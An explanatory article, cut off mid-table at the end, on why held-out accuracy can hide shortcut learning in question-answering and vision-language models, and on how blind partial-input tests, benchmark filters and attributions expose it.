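# Why held-out accuracy can hide the weaknesses of question-answering and vision-language models, and how well diagnostic tests and attributions expose them

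## What does accuracy on a held-out set measure?

In question answering, a machine-learning model receives a question, usually with a photograph, a table or a passage of text, and has to return the answer. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text; Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon are current examples. Researchers mostly judge such models by held-out accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly in a set that its developers kept out of training. Held-out accuracy is easy to compute and makes models easy to rank, but a model can score well without using the image, the passage or most of the question.

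### The tasks, the datasets and the scores

Much of the evidence is based on three public datasets, one each for images, tables and passages. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the questions for all three.

In *VQA* (visual question answering), Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected 614,163 questions, three for each of 204,721 photographs, and ten people's answers to each question. They told the workers who wrote the questions to imagine a smart robot that could name every object in the picture, and to stump it with a question that any human could answer by looking. One worker asked, "How many slices of pizza are there?"

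WikiTableQuestions, introduced in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (Pasupat and Liang, 2015), contains 22,033 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables. One table lists the Summer Olympics by year, city, country and number of nations, and one of its questions asks how many more participants there were in 1900 than in the first year. The answer takes two lookups and a subtraction (24 − 14 = 10). *SQuAD*, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), contains 107,785 questions about prose passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer is always a span, a run of words in the passage.

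Each dataset has its own scoring rule. On WikiTableQuestions, an answer is either right or wrong. People often describe the same photograph differently (one may say "white" and another "off-white"), so VQA scores an answer as min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of people who gave the same answer. Three or more matches earn full credit, and two earn two thirds.

SQuAD uses two scores. Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of predicted words that appear in the reference, and recall, the share of reference words that appear in the prediction. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough", exact match is zero. Ignoring "the", precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/4, so F1 is 2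 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. To measure human performance, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against the other workers', which gave 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most of the mismatches were over inessential words, as in this example.

Some tests for current vision-language models require much more than a short answer. In *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark*, Doshi and Caine (2026) announced a Google test of agents, models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, on complex visual material. *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that helped launch it, describes 200 private tasks in which the agent has to produce a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a report from files such as engineering schematics and clinical scans. An AI judge checks each piece of work against about 70 weighted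 criteria. Claude Fable 5.2 came first, meeting 57% of the harder criteria by weight. The headline figure is still an average over a fixed set of tasks, and it has the same limits as average accuracy on short-answer questions.

### What a random split estimates

A model's score on its own training examples is a poor guide, because the most complicated model will usually score highest on them, even if the data are noise. The University of Edinburgh's introductory course notes, *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, describe the usual remedy of dividing the data into three parts. Developers fit the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose among variants of it, and report the chosen variant's score on the test set. The validation and test sets are both held out, but the chosen variant's validation score tends to be too high, because the best of many variants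 probably scored highest partly by chance.

Repeatedly checking results on the test set does the same damage. The Edinburgh notes mention a competitor on Kaggle, a site for prediction contests, who reached second place on the public leaderboard after many small adjustments. When the organisers ranked everyone again on a second test set, the entry dropped below one of the available baselines. VQA's organisers guard against this with a reserve set whose results they never publish. If a method does much better on the standard test than on the reserve, they investigate.

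A test set that nobody has misused in this way estimates a definite quantity. Let ℓ be the loss on one example, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The empirical error of a model f on n held-out examples is the average loss,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and accuracy is one minus this. The expected error is R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over the whole distribution from which the examples come; in effect, the error on an unlimited supply of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the conditions under which the empirical error is a valid measure of the expected error. The held-out examples must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be independent draws from one distribution. And there must be enough of them.

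Researchers usually get training and test examples from one distribution by splitting the data at random, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. SQuAD was split by article, with 80% of the articles used for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Pasupat and Liang likewise set aside 20% of their tables, with all the questions about them. Models are therefore tested on new passages and tables, which is harder than answering new questions about familiar ones. But the new material comes from the same website as the training material, and the same pool of workers wrote the questions under the same instructions, so any habits those workers had in phrasing questions or choosing answers appear in both the training and test sets.

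Held-out accuracy estimates how well the model would do on more questions produced in the same way. The Edinburgh notes say it is a big assumption that future examples will come from the same distribution, and "usually wrong", because the world changes. A claim such as "this model understands photographs" goes further. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that anyone who draws such a conclusion from a benchmark has to state and defend extra assumptions, for instance that the dataset's questions adequately represent the task in the claim.

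### How an average hides a small category

An accurate estimate of a model's average performance can still describe the model poorly, even for questions of exactly the same kind as those in the held-out set. Suppose the set has 10,000 questions about photographs, and 200 of them ask for a count.

| Questions | Number | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| All others | 9,800 | 9,310 | 95% |
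| Whole set | 10,000 | 9,330 | 93.3% |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The standard error is then √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly the typical distance between the score on such a sample and the score on the whole population. For the 93.3% score on 10,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.933 × 0.067 / 10,000), or about 0.25 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 92.8% to 93.8%.

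This is an excellent measurement by ordinary standards, but nobody could tell from it that the model fails nine counting questions in ten. If the model got every counting question wrong, it would still score 93.1%, within one standard error of 93.3%. A bigger test set wouldn't help. Ten times as many questions in the same proportions would shrink the standard error to 0.08 points, but the score would stay around 93.3%. Scoring the 200 counting questions separately reveals the weakness, because accuracy on them is only 10%, with a standard error of about 2 points.

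The simple formula also understates the standard error for some datasets. SQuAD has several questions on each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On DROP, another reading test, Miller found that accounting for this dependence made the standard error about three times as large. A correction of that size would widen the interval in the counting example, but it would not make the counting failure easier to see.

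Published results show a similar but less extreme pattern. The best model in the original VQA paper scored 57.75% overall, but 80.50% on yes/no questions and 36.77% on questions whose answer is a number, which make up 12.31% of the dataset. Agrawal and colleagues found it particularly poor on higher counts, such as five or more. People scored 83.30% overall and 83.39% on number questions. An early SQuAD model with an overall F1 of 51.0% ranged from 72.1% when the answer was a date to 31.2% when it was a verb phrase.

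A ranking can mislead in the same way. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score, 64%, on Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of 161 tasks about scientific images, but it led in only three of the eight domains. A laboratory working in one of the other five could do as well or better with a lower-ranked model.

### What sorting the scores cannot find

A weakness in a rare category, such as counting questions, is the easiest kind to find because the held-out set already contains the evidence. Someone only has to think of the category and sort the examples by it. Accuracy can also miss two things that no sorting of the held-out set will reveal.

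Held-out accuracy does not measure how a model behaves on kinds of input that the held-out set lacks. By design, every SQuAD question has its answer somewhere in the passage, although 2.6% of the held-out questions were marked unanswerable by at least one of the extra workers. A model that always returns a span, however poor the fit, is therefore generally not penalized for it. It will also return a span when a user asks about something the passage does not mention. For WikiTableQuestions, Pasupat and Liang picked only tables with at least eight rows and five columns, so the score is no evidence about smaller ones. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) point out in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* that high accuracy indicates a good model only if the test set represents the real task. That is hard to check by hand with datasets this large.

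The other is a right answer reached for the wrong reason. Asked how many events in the Olympic table were in Athens, a model should answer 2, for 1896 and 2004. A program that counted the Games with the largest number of nations would also return 2, because 2008 and 2012 tie at 204. Pasupat and Liang noticed in their own system that when the target is a small number, many nonsensical programs produce it, and the scoring rule gives them the same credit as a sensible one. One lucky answer has little effect on the accuracy estimate. But if a wrong method works on most of the held-out set, the score is high and accurate, and the method still fails as soon as conditions change.

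Mudrakarta and colleagues examined three question-answering models. They showed one a photograph of a building and asked, "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" It correctly answered "very". It gave the same answer when they asked how spherical the bricks were and how fast the bricks were speaking. People who write sensible questions about photographs have little reason to ask either of the last two, so a held-out set will rarely reveal the fault, and the model's answer to the original question will count as correct.

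A shortcut is a pattern in a dataset that lets a model predict the right answer without the ability the task is meant to test. In the bricks example, the shortcut may be that "very" is a common answer to questions that begin with "how" and an adjective, though one example isn't enough to establish that. A diagnostic test is a set of examples built to check one specific ability or failure, rather than to sample the whole task. A few hundred questions with their adjectives swapped would be a diagnostic test.

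Overstability means giving the same answer after a change to the input that should alter the answer, as the model did with "spherical". Oversensitivity means giving a different answer after a change that should not matter, such as an alteration to the photograph too slight for a person to see. A model can have both faults, and they need different tests.

An attribution is a score for how much a part of the input contributed to the model's output. In the bricks question, only a few words, including "how" and "bricks", had high attributions. "Symmetrical" had a low one, which led the researchers to try replacing it.

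## Why can a model score well without doing the task?

A shortcut raises a model's held-out score only if the pattern it relies on also appears in the held-out examples. When the data is split at random, the pattern nearly always does appear there, partly because the same people wrote the training and held-out examples.

### Shared writers and shared sources

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) measured how much the people who write a dataset's examples affect the accuracy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It used three datasets that record who wrote each example. In one of them, a set of multiple-choice science questions called OpenBookQA, one person wrote 24% of the examples. Adding the writer's ID to each question raised BERT's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4%. The ID contains no information about science, so it can only help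 if writers' habits correlate with particular answers. BERT could also identify many of the most prolific writers from their wording alone, so a model can pick up such habits without the ID.

Geva and colleagues then split the data by writer. For each of five small groups of OpenBookQA writers, they trained BERT on everyone else's questions and tested it on the group's own. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size. To check whether those writers had simply asked harder questions, they took the most prolific writers and moved 10% to 30% of each one's questions into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, although the questions were no easier. On MNLI, a much larger dataset with 380 writers, the same change made little difference, so the problem is probably worst where a few people wrote most of the questions.

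Models can also exploit regularities in the source material. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues describe models that detect the grass and miss a cow on a beach. Another model that seemed to find pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. One of the models that Mudrakarta and colleagues examined relied on the order of the rows in Wikipedia tables. Collecting more data in the same way rarely helps, because the larger collection has the same regularities.

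### Several rules with one score

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three work equally well on held-out pictures with the same layout. The network learned the position rule, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position.

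Geirhos and colleagues point to the training process, as well as the pictures, to explain why the network learned position instead of shape. With the usual training objective, a network tends to stop learning once it has found a simple rule that predicts the labels, and the usual optimisation methods favour simple functions. The network's design also mattered, because it had separate weights for every position in the picture. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights everywhere, could not have taken this shortcut.

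D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. The model it returns can then depend on arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

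Their simplest case is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the length of an infection D. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 days gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10 days. Both pairs fit the first weeks equally well but forecast different epidemics. In the researchers' simulation, two such forecasts had peaks orders of magnitude apart, and the starting value of D in the fitting determined which forecast the model produced.

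D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the shortcut beats the intended method on held-out data. For example, doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion they judge cancerous. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph doesn't show. If so, the most accurate model on such photographs has to use the ink, and every well-trained model will have the same fault. With underspecification, a sound model could score just as well as a faulty one, and repeated training runs will fail in different ways.

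*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) tested that difference by training 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, changing only the random seed. In MNLI, the model has to decide whether one sentence implies another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out pairs. The paper then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The first sentence does not imply the second, but they contain the same words, and in MNLI a large overlap in words usually goes with an implication. Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the copies.

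Picking the copy with the best held-out score would not have solved the problem. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT and found almost no relation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on the wider set of tests that the swaps come from (a rank correlation of 0.07). Image models varied similarly. Fifty copies of one classifier averaged 75.9% on ordinary held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A larger model with far more training data did much better on the pixelated photographs, but its copies still differed more on altered photographs than on ordinary ones.

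### Yellow and green bananas

Suppose a dataset asks "What colour is the banana?" about every photograph, and 90% of the bananas are yellow and 10% are green in both the training and held-out sets. One model always answers "yellow" without using the image. Another uses the image and gets the colour right 90% of the time, for yellow and green bananas alike. Both models would score about 90% on the held-out set.

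| Test questions | Always "yellow" | Uses the image |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out set (90% yellow) | 90% | 90% |
| Green bananas only | 0% | 90% |
| Balanced set (50% yellow) | 50% | 90% |

On the held-out set, the second model scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9, the same as the first. If it were right only 85% of the time, a developer who went by held-out accuracy would choose the first model, which never uses the image.

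Combining the two methods does not help. Suppose a model reads the banana in a photograph as green. Yellow bananas that it misreads make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of all cases, and green bananas that it reads correctly make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, so the banana is as likely to be yellow as green. Even a model that weighs its reading against the known frequencies therefore cannot beat 90%, so being able to see colours with 90% reliability adds nothing to accuracy on this dataset.

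Current models sometimes behave like the first model. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that three vision-language models, including Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, kept part of their scores on a set of spatial tasks after researchers removed the images. Many of the remaining scores came from repeating a single answer that matched a frequent label.

### How much a model loses by ignoring the image

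Training usually minimises cross-entropy loss rather than maximising accuracy directly. This loss depends on how much probability the model gives to the right answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 3.32 bits. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* how much this loss increases if a model ignores the image.

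Let V be an image, Q a question about it and A the right answer, all three random because the example is random. The model, with weights θ, gives answer a the probability p_θ(a | q, v). Its expected loss is

L(θ) = E[−log p_θ(A | Q, V)].

The conditional entropy H(A | Q) is the average uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows only the question. H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also sees the image. The difference between them is the conditional mutual information I(A; V | Q), which is how much the image adds to what the question already reveals about the answer. Ahmed and colleagues proved that

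L(θ_text) − L(θ*) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

where θ* is the best model of all and θ_text is the best model whose answers do not depend on the image.

To prove this, let c be the information the model uses and p the true distribution of answers given c. If the model predicts the distribution r, its expected loss is H(p) + KL(p ‖ r). The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far r is from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if r equals p. The best prediction is therefore p itself, with a loss equal to the entropy H(p). This means that the lowest possible average loss is H(A | Q, V) for a model that uses both the question and the image, and H(A | Q) for a model that uses only the question. Subtracting the first from the second gives the result.

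In the banana dataset, the best model that ignores the image gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 and "green" 0.1. Its loss is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits. If the photograph determines the colour, H(A | Q, V) is zero, and the whole 0.469 bits is extra loss from ignoring the image. The extra loss would be 1 bit with equal numbers of yellow and green bananas, and 0.08 bits with 99% yellow bananas. Loss is also averaged over all the questions in a dataset, so if only one question in a hundred is about bananas, they contribute less than 0.005 bits.

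The loss reflects some differences between models that accuracy misses. The model that weighs 90%-reliable readings against the known frequencies has a loss about 0.21 bits lower than the best model without the image, even though both are 90% accurate.

The result concerns the best possible models, which can represent any distribution and minimise the loss exactly. Ahmed and colleagues note that it does not show that trained models ignore the image. A gap of 0.469 bits is a real incentive to use the photograph. They suspect that training still favours the text, because the language part of a vision-language model has usually learned a great deal before training on images begins, but the proof does not establish this.

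The gap is also hard to measure in real datasets, but one experiment provides a rough guide. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same questions with and without the images. On average, the image added 77 points to accuracy on questions about scanned documents and only 1 point on a set of medical exam questions. These differences in accuracy can't be converted into bits, but they suggest that the amount a model loses by ignoring the image varies greatly between datasets.

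The same reasoning applies to any input that the other inputs make predictable. *APT* (2026) and *LangForce* (2026) apply it to robots that receive a camera image and a written instruction. In most of the training data, a given scene nearly always comes with the same instruction, so a model can infer the task from the scene and largely ignore the words. A model may also use an image but ignore the relevant part. According to *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), this can happen whenever the question and the broad content of the scene reliably predict the answer in the training data.

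### Large changes in behaviour that accuracy missed

If accuracy barely depends on whether a model uses the image, it should be possible to change the model's use of images a lot without changing its accuracy much. Ahmed and colleagues ran a training experiment that comes close to doing this. They studied cases where the image is blank or belongs to a different question. Models often answer as if they had the right image, a behaviour that Asadi and colleagues had named "mirage" earlier in 2026. Ordinary training data contain no such cases, so two models that agree on every ordinary example have the same loss, even if they behave very differently on a blank image.

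The method, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the connection between a model's vision and language parts to match each question with its own image. The second trains the language part on 3,000 questions, each in four versions: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as a different chest X-ray), and a wrong image of another kind. The model learns to answer the first version and decline the other three. The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 new questions in the same four versions. An AI judge, given a caption of the image the model received, decided whether each response treated a blank or wrong image as valid evidence.

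The experiment covered ten models, some trained with several seeds, for 15 configurations in all. The share of blank and wrong images that the models answered as if they were valid fell in every configuration, from between 45.0% and 88.2% to between 2.9% and 18.1%. Accuracy on the right images rose in seven configurations and fell in eight, changing by less than seven points in all but one. On MMStar, a benchmark of questions chosen because they need the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 38.0% of blank and wrong images as if they were valid before the experiment's training and 5.2% after, though it wasn't trained on that benchmark. Its accuracy went from 56.3% to 56.7%.

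Ahmed and colleagues found even clearer evidence in an ablation, a version of the experiment with some parts left out. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions with only the right images, which is the normal practice, its accuracy on 500 development questions rose from 49.0% to 56.2%. But it also answered as if the image were valid for 96.4% of blank and wrong images, up from 44.7%, and accuracy alone would not have shown this.

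However, a model can decline to answer when an image is blank and still answer questions about real X-rays largely from the wording. Across four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on blank images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images of the same kind. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy did not measure this behaviour, but much weaker evidence about how the original models used valid images.

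The judge also overcounted mirages. In an audit of 420 responses, weighted to represent the full set, the mirage rate was 24.6% by human labels and 39.0% by the judge's. By the human labels, the rate for the one model in the audit still fell from 39.4% to 11.8%, so the judge's errors do not explain the drop.

Ahmed and colleagues proved that a model that ignores the image cannot minimize the loss if the loss includes a certain term comparing the right image with wrong ones. But when they trained a model with exactly that term, the mirage rate stayed near its original level. TIDE's first stage uses a related but different comparison, and it contributed little in the one model for which they tested the second stage alone (6.1% with the second stage alone, 6.0% with both). Nearly all of the improvement in that model came from the second stage, which shows the model blank and wrong images and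 trains it to decline to answer.

Training also made the models decline more questions that they should have answered. They wrongly declined between 2.5% and 44.3% of the questions that came with the right image, compared with 0.7% to 15.2% before training. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across runs that differed only in their seed. One of the two InternVL3-8B runs had the lowest mirage rate of any configuration, but it also wrongly declined 44.3% of these questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. On MMStar, the increase in wrongly declined questions was much smaller, from 0.7% to 2.7%.

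## Can a benchmark be answered without the image or the passage?

In a partial-input test, researchers remove part of the input that a task is supposed to require, such as the image or the passage, and score the answers as usual. They compare this score with the score on the full input and with the score expected from guessing. Blind accuracy is a model's accuracy on questions about images when it receives no image.

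The comparison with guessing matters because most current benchmarks are multiple-choice. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions from the text alone and guesses at random on the rest. If guessing is right with probability c, blind accuracy is b = k + (1 − k)c, so

k = (b − c) / (1 − c).

With four options, c is 25%, so a blind accuracy of 40% means the model answers only 20% of the questions correctly without guessing. The formula is rough because models can often rule out an option or two even when they can't identify the answer, but it is a better measure than the raw score of how much the text reveals.

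### Early tests

*Ask Your Neurons* (2015) trained one model on the questions and images of the early dataset DAQUAR, and another on the questions alone. The full model answered 19.43% of the test questions correctly and the question-only model 17.15%. People answering without the images got only 7.86% right, presumably because they had not learned which answers were common in DAQUAR. The VQA dataset had similar regularities. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) reports that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" is correct 87% of the time.

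Researchers also ran partial-input tests on natural language inference, the task in MNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI, a large dataset for this task, the premises are photo captions and crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. A model given only the hypothesis should be right about a third of the time, because the answer depends on the premise. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, trained BERT on the hypotheses alone and got 70.1%, against 88.3% with both sentences. One reason for the high hypothesis-only score is that workers who had to contradict a premise tended to use particular words, which a model can learn.

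Feng and colleagues describe the standard procedure, in which researchers keep only one part of the input in every training and test example, train a new model from scratch on what remains, and test it. Recent studies of vision-language models mostly skip the training and give an existing model the questions without the images. This measures what the model can already answer, which may be much less than it could learn to answer from patterns in the dataset.

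### Frontier models without images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro. The models answered questions from six benchmarks, three medical or biological and three on general academic subjects and video, once with the images or video frames and once without. Both runs used the same instructions, so the models were told to answer from the image even when they weren't given one.

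Asadi and colleagues calculated a "mirage score" for each model and benchmark by dividing accuracy without images by accuracy with them. Each model's average score across the benchmarks was between 70% and 80%. The benchmarks' averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks generally at the upper end.

These figures overstate how much the models knew, because the mirage score does not correct for guessing. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about radiology images. A model that scores 80% with the images would have a mirage score of about 62% if it guessed at random without them. On the four-option questions of MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% without images and 76.0% with them, a ratio, or mirage score, of 63%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the ratio to 45%.

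Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model on every benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them, but some of their own counts contradict this. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, Gemini-3-Pro answered 32.1% correctly without images (335 of 1,042) and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. Its accuracy without images was still well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

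After training on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, the text-only model Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, beat every frontier model it was compared with on the benchmark's held-out test. It also beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers before this training. The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA's wording gives away many answers. It is not evidence that the model has more knowledge of X-rays, because the model had trained on questions from the same dataset and the radiologists presumably had not.

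The wording of the instructions also affects blind accuracy. Asadi and colleagues reran GPT-5.1 on three of the benchmarks, telling it that the image had been removed and that it should give its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three, and on MMMU-Pro it fell in 23 of 30 subjects and rose in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answering as if it had an image uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. But the extra instruction also told GPT-5.1 to rely on its knowledge and write down its reason, and either could have changed its answers. Whatever the cause, researchers who tell models to guess may underestimate how many questions the models can answer blind.

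A model may also score low without the images only because it refuses to answer. When Ahmed and colleagues withheld the images, GPT-5.5 returned an empty response 78.9% of the time.

### Removing the questions that models answer blind

If a benchmark contains questions that models can answer without the image, an obvious remedy is to delete them. Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing a chosen group of models. Each model answers the whole benchmark without images. The filter deletes every question that at least one of them got right, and the models then answer the remaining questions with images. An optional extra step trains a text-only model to find more questions to delete, but Asadi and colleagues did not use it in their experiment with three models:

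| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Gemini-3-Pro stayed in first place on all three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical exam questions, but they ended up only 1.1 and 2.0 points apart. With so few questions left, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the new order may be due to chance. The loss of GPT-5.1's 8-point lead over Gemini-2.5-Pro on MMMU-Pro is more informative, because that lead came entirely from questions that at least one of the three models had answered without the image.

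The filter also deletes many questions because a model guessed correctly, so a deleted question is not necessarily one that the text gives away. If n models guess independently among m options, at least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ. For three models, this is 58% with four options and 49% with five, compared with the 74% to 77% of questions that B-Clean deleted. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to five models, it flagged 61.0% of their multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 69.9% expected from five random guessers.

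The scores on the remaining questions also don't measure visual ability. A model that ignored the image and always gave the same answer to the same question would score zero, because the filter removed every question it answers correctly. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions even with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating these scores as absolute or comparing them with the scores of models that were not part of the filtering.

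*MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used a filter that is less sensitive to luck. Five models answered each of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks eight times without the image. The filter deleted a question only if average accuracy was above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions. It removed 9,465 questions, 40.7% of the total. Without the images, average accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, the set of college-level questions from which MMMU-Pro was made.

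Yuan and colleagues then deleted questions that nearly every model got right with the image, and questions with wrong answer keys or similar defects, which left 7,262. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but their ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.98). Twenty-one moved by one place at most, though Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by four and GPT-5 by three. The models ranged from small open ones to the strongest commercial ones, and differences that large are likely to survive almost any filter. Questions that don't need the image are more of a concern when choosing between two models with similar scores.

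### Video questions and newer models

Questions about video might seem harder to answer without the visual input, since many concern events that unfold over time. Video-MME, a widely used video benchmark, excludes questions that a leading model could answer without the video. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave seven newer models the questions and answer options from Video-MME and two other benchmarks, without the video or subtitles.

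| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME | 25.0% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Video-MMMU | 9.8% | 38.6% | 41.0% | 52.7% | 61.1% |
| MMVU | 19.8% | 46.6% | 57.1% | 60.6% | 63.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that text alone is enough to answer 40–60% of the questions, but that count includes lucky guesses. Corrected for guessing with the formula at the start of this section, the results suggest that Gemini-3.1-Pro could answer about 44% of the questions on Video-MME, 57% on Video-MMMU and 54% on MMVU without the video, which is still a lot.

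Some questions and their options make the right answer obvious. One asks how a cookie changes after being decorated, and the right option is that it becomes more colourful. Another asks where a person is pouring cooking oil, and the wok is the only sensible choice among the sink, the floor and the counter. Many others need only outside knowledge, and this was the largest category in Video-MMMU and MMVU. A filter based on one model therefore goes out of date as later models learn more.

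Zhang and colleagues also found that larger or newer models improved mainly in blind accuracy, while the gain from adding the video often stayed flat or shrank. This does not prove that the models' use of video stopped improving, because the gain tends to shrink as blind accuracy rises. A model that is right 58% of the time without the video can gain at most 42 points from it.

Training on questions that don't need the video can also make a model worse. GPT-5-mini could answer 30.9% of one popular training set from the text alone. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining questions, its average score on the three benchmarks rose from 57.2% to 59.5%. Training on the full set instead lowered it to 53.3%.

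The newest blind scores are much lower. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested 20 models on 960 questions from ten benchmarks, with each question cut down to the right answer and one wrong one. GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with the images and 54.3% without, and Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 93.5% and 55.2%. Guessing gives 50%, so these models got only about 9% and 10% of the answers from the text. Their mirage scores would still be around 60%, so that ratio can be very misleading when there are few options.

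These results probably differ from those of the other studies because the questions are different. Many of the questions in HumanVQA are about spatial relations, negation or small details in a photograph, and general knowledge is seldom enough to answer them. The results don't mean that newer models rely less on text, although GPT-4.1, a much older model, had the highest blind score of the 20, at 59.6%, and none of the others reached 57%.

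### Knowledge or patterns in the test set?

A model may answer a question blind because it knows the subject, or because the benchmark's answers follow a pattern. Someone who wants to repair the benchmark needs to know which. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, devised a way to separate the two, the Test-set Stress-Test:

1. Split the test questions at random into five groups, or folds.
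2. Train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and right answers in four of the folds.
3. Have it answer the questions in the fifth fold. Give each question x a score s(x), which is the probability the model assigned to the right option or, for a numerical question, a measure of how close its answer came.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the one left out, and average s(x) over all the questions.
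5. Subtract the average score of the same model without the training.

Each model is tested only on questions it has not trained on, so memorising answers does not help. Any improvement from training must therefore come from patterns the questions share. The score before this training reflects what the model had already learned, which could include benchmark questions as well as general knowledge.

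| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
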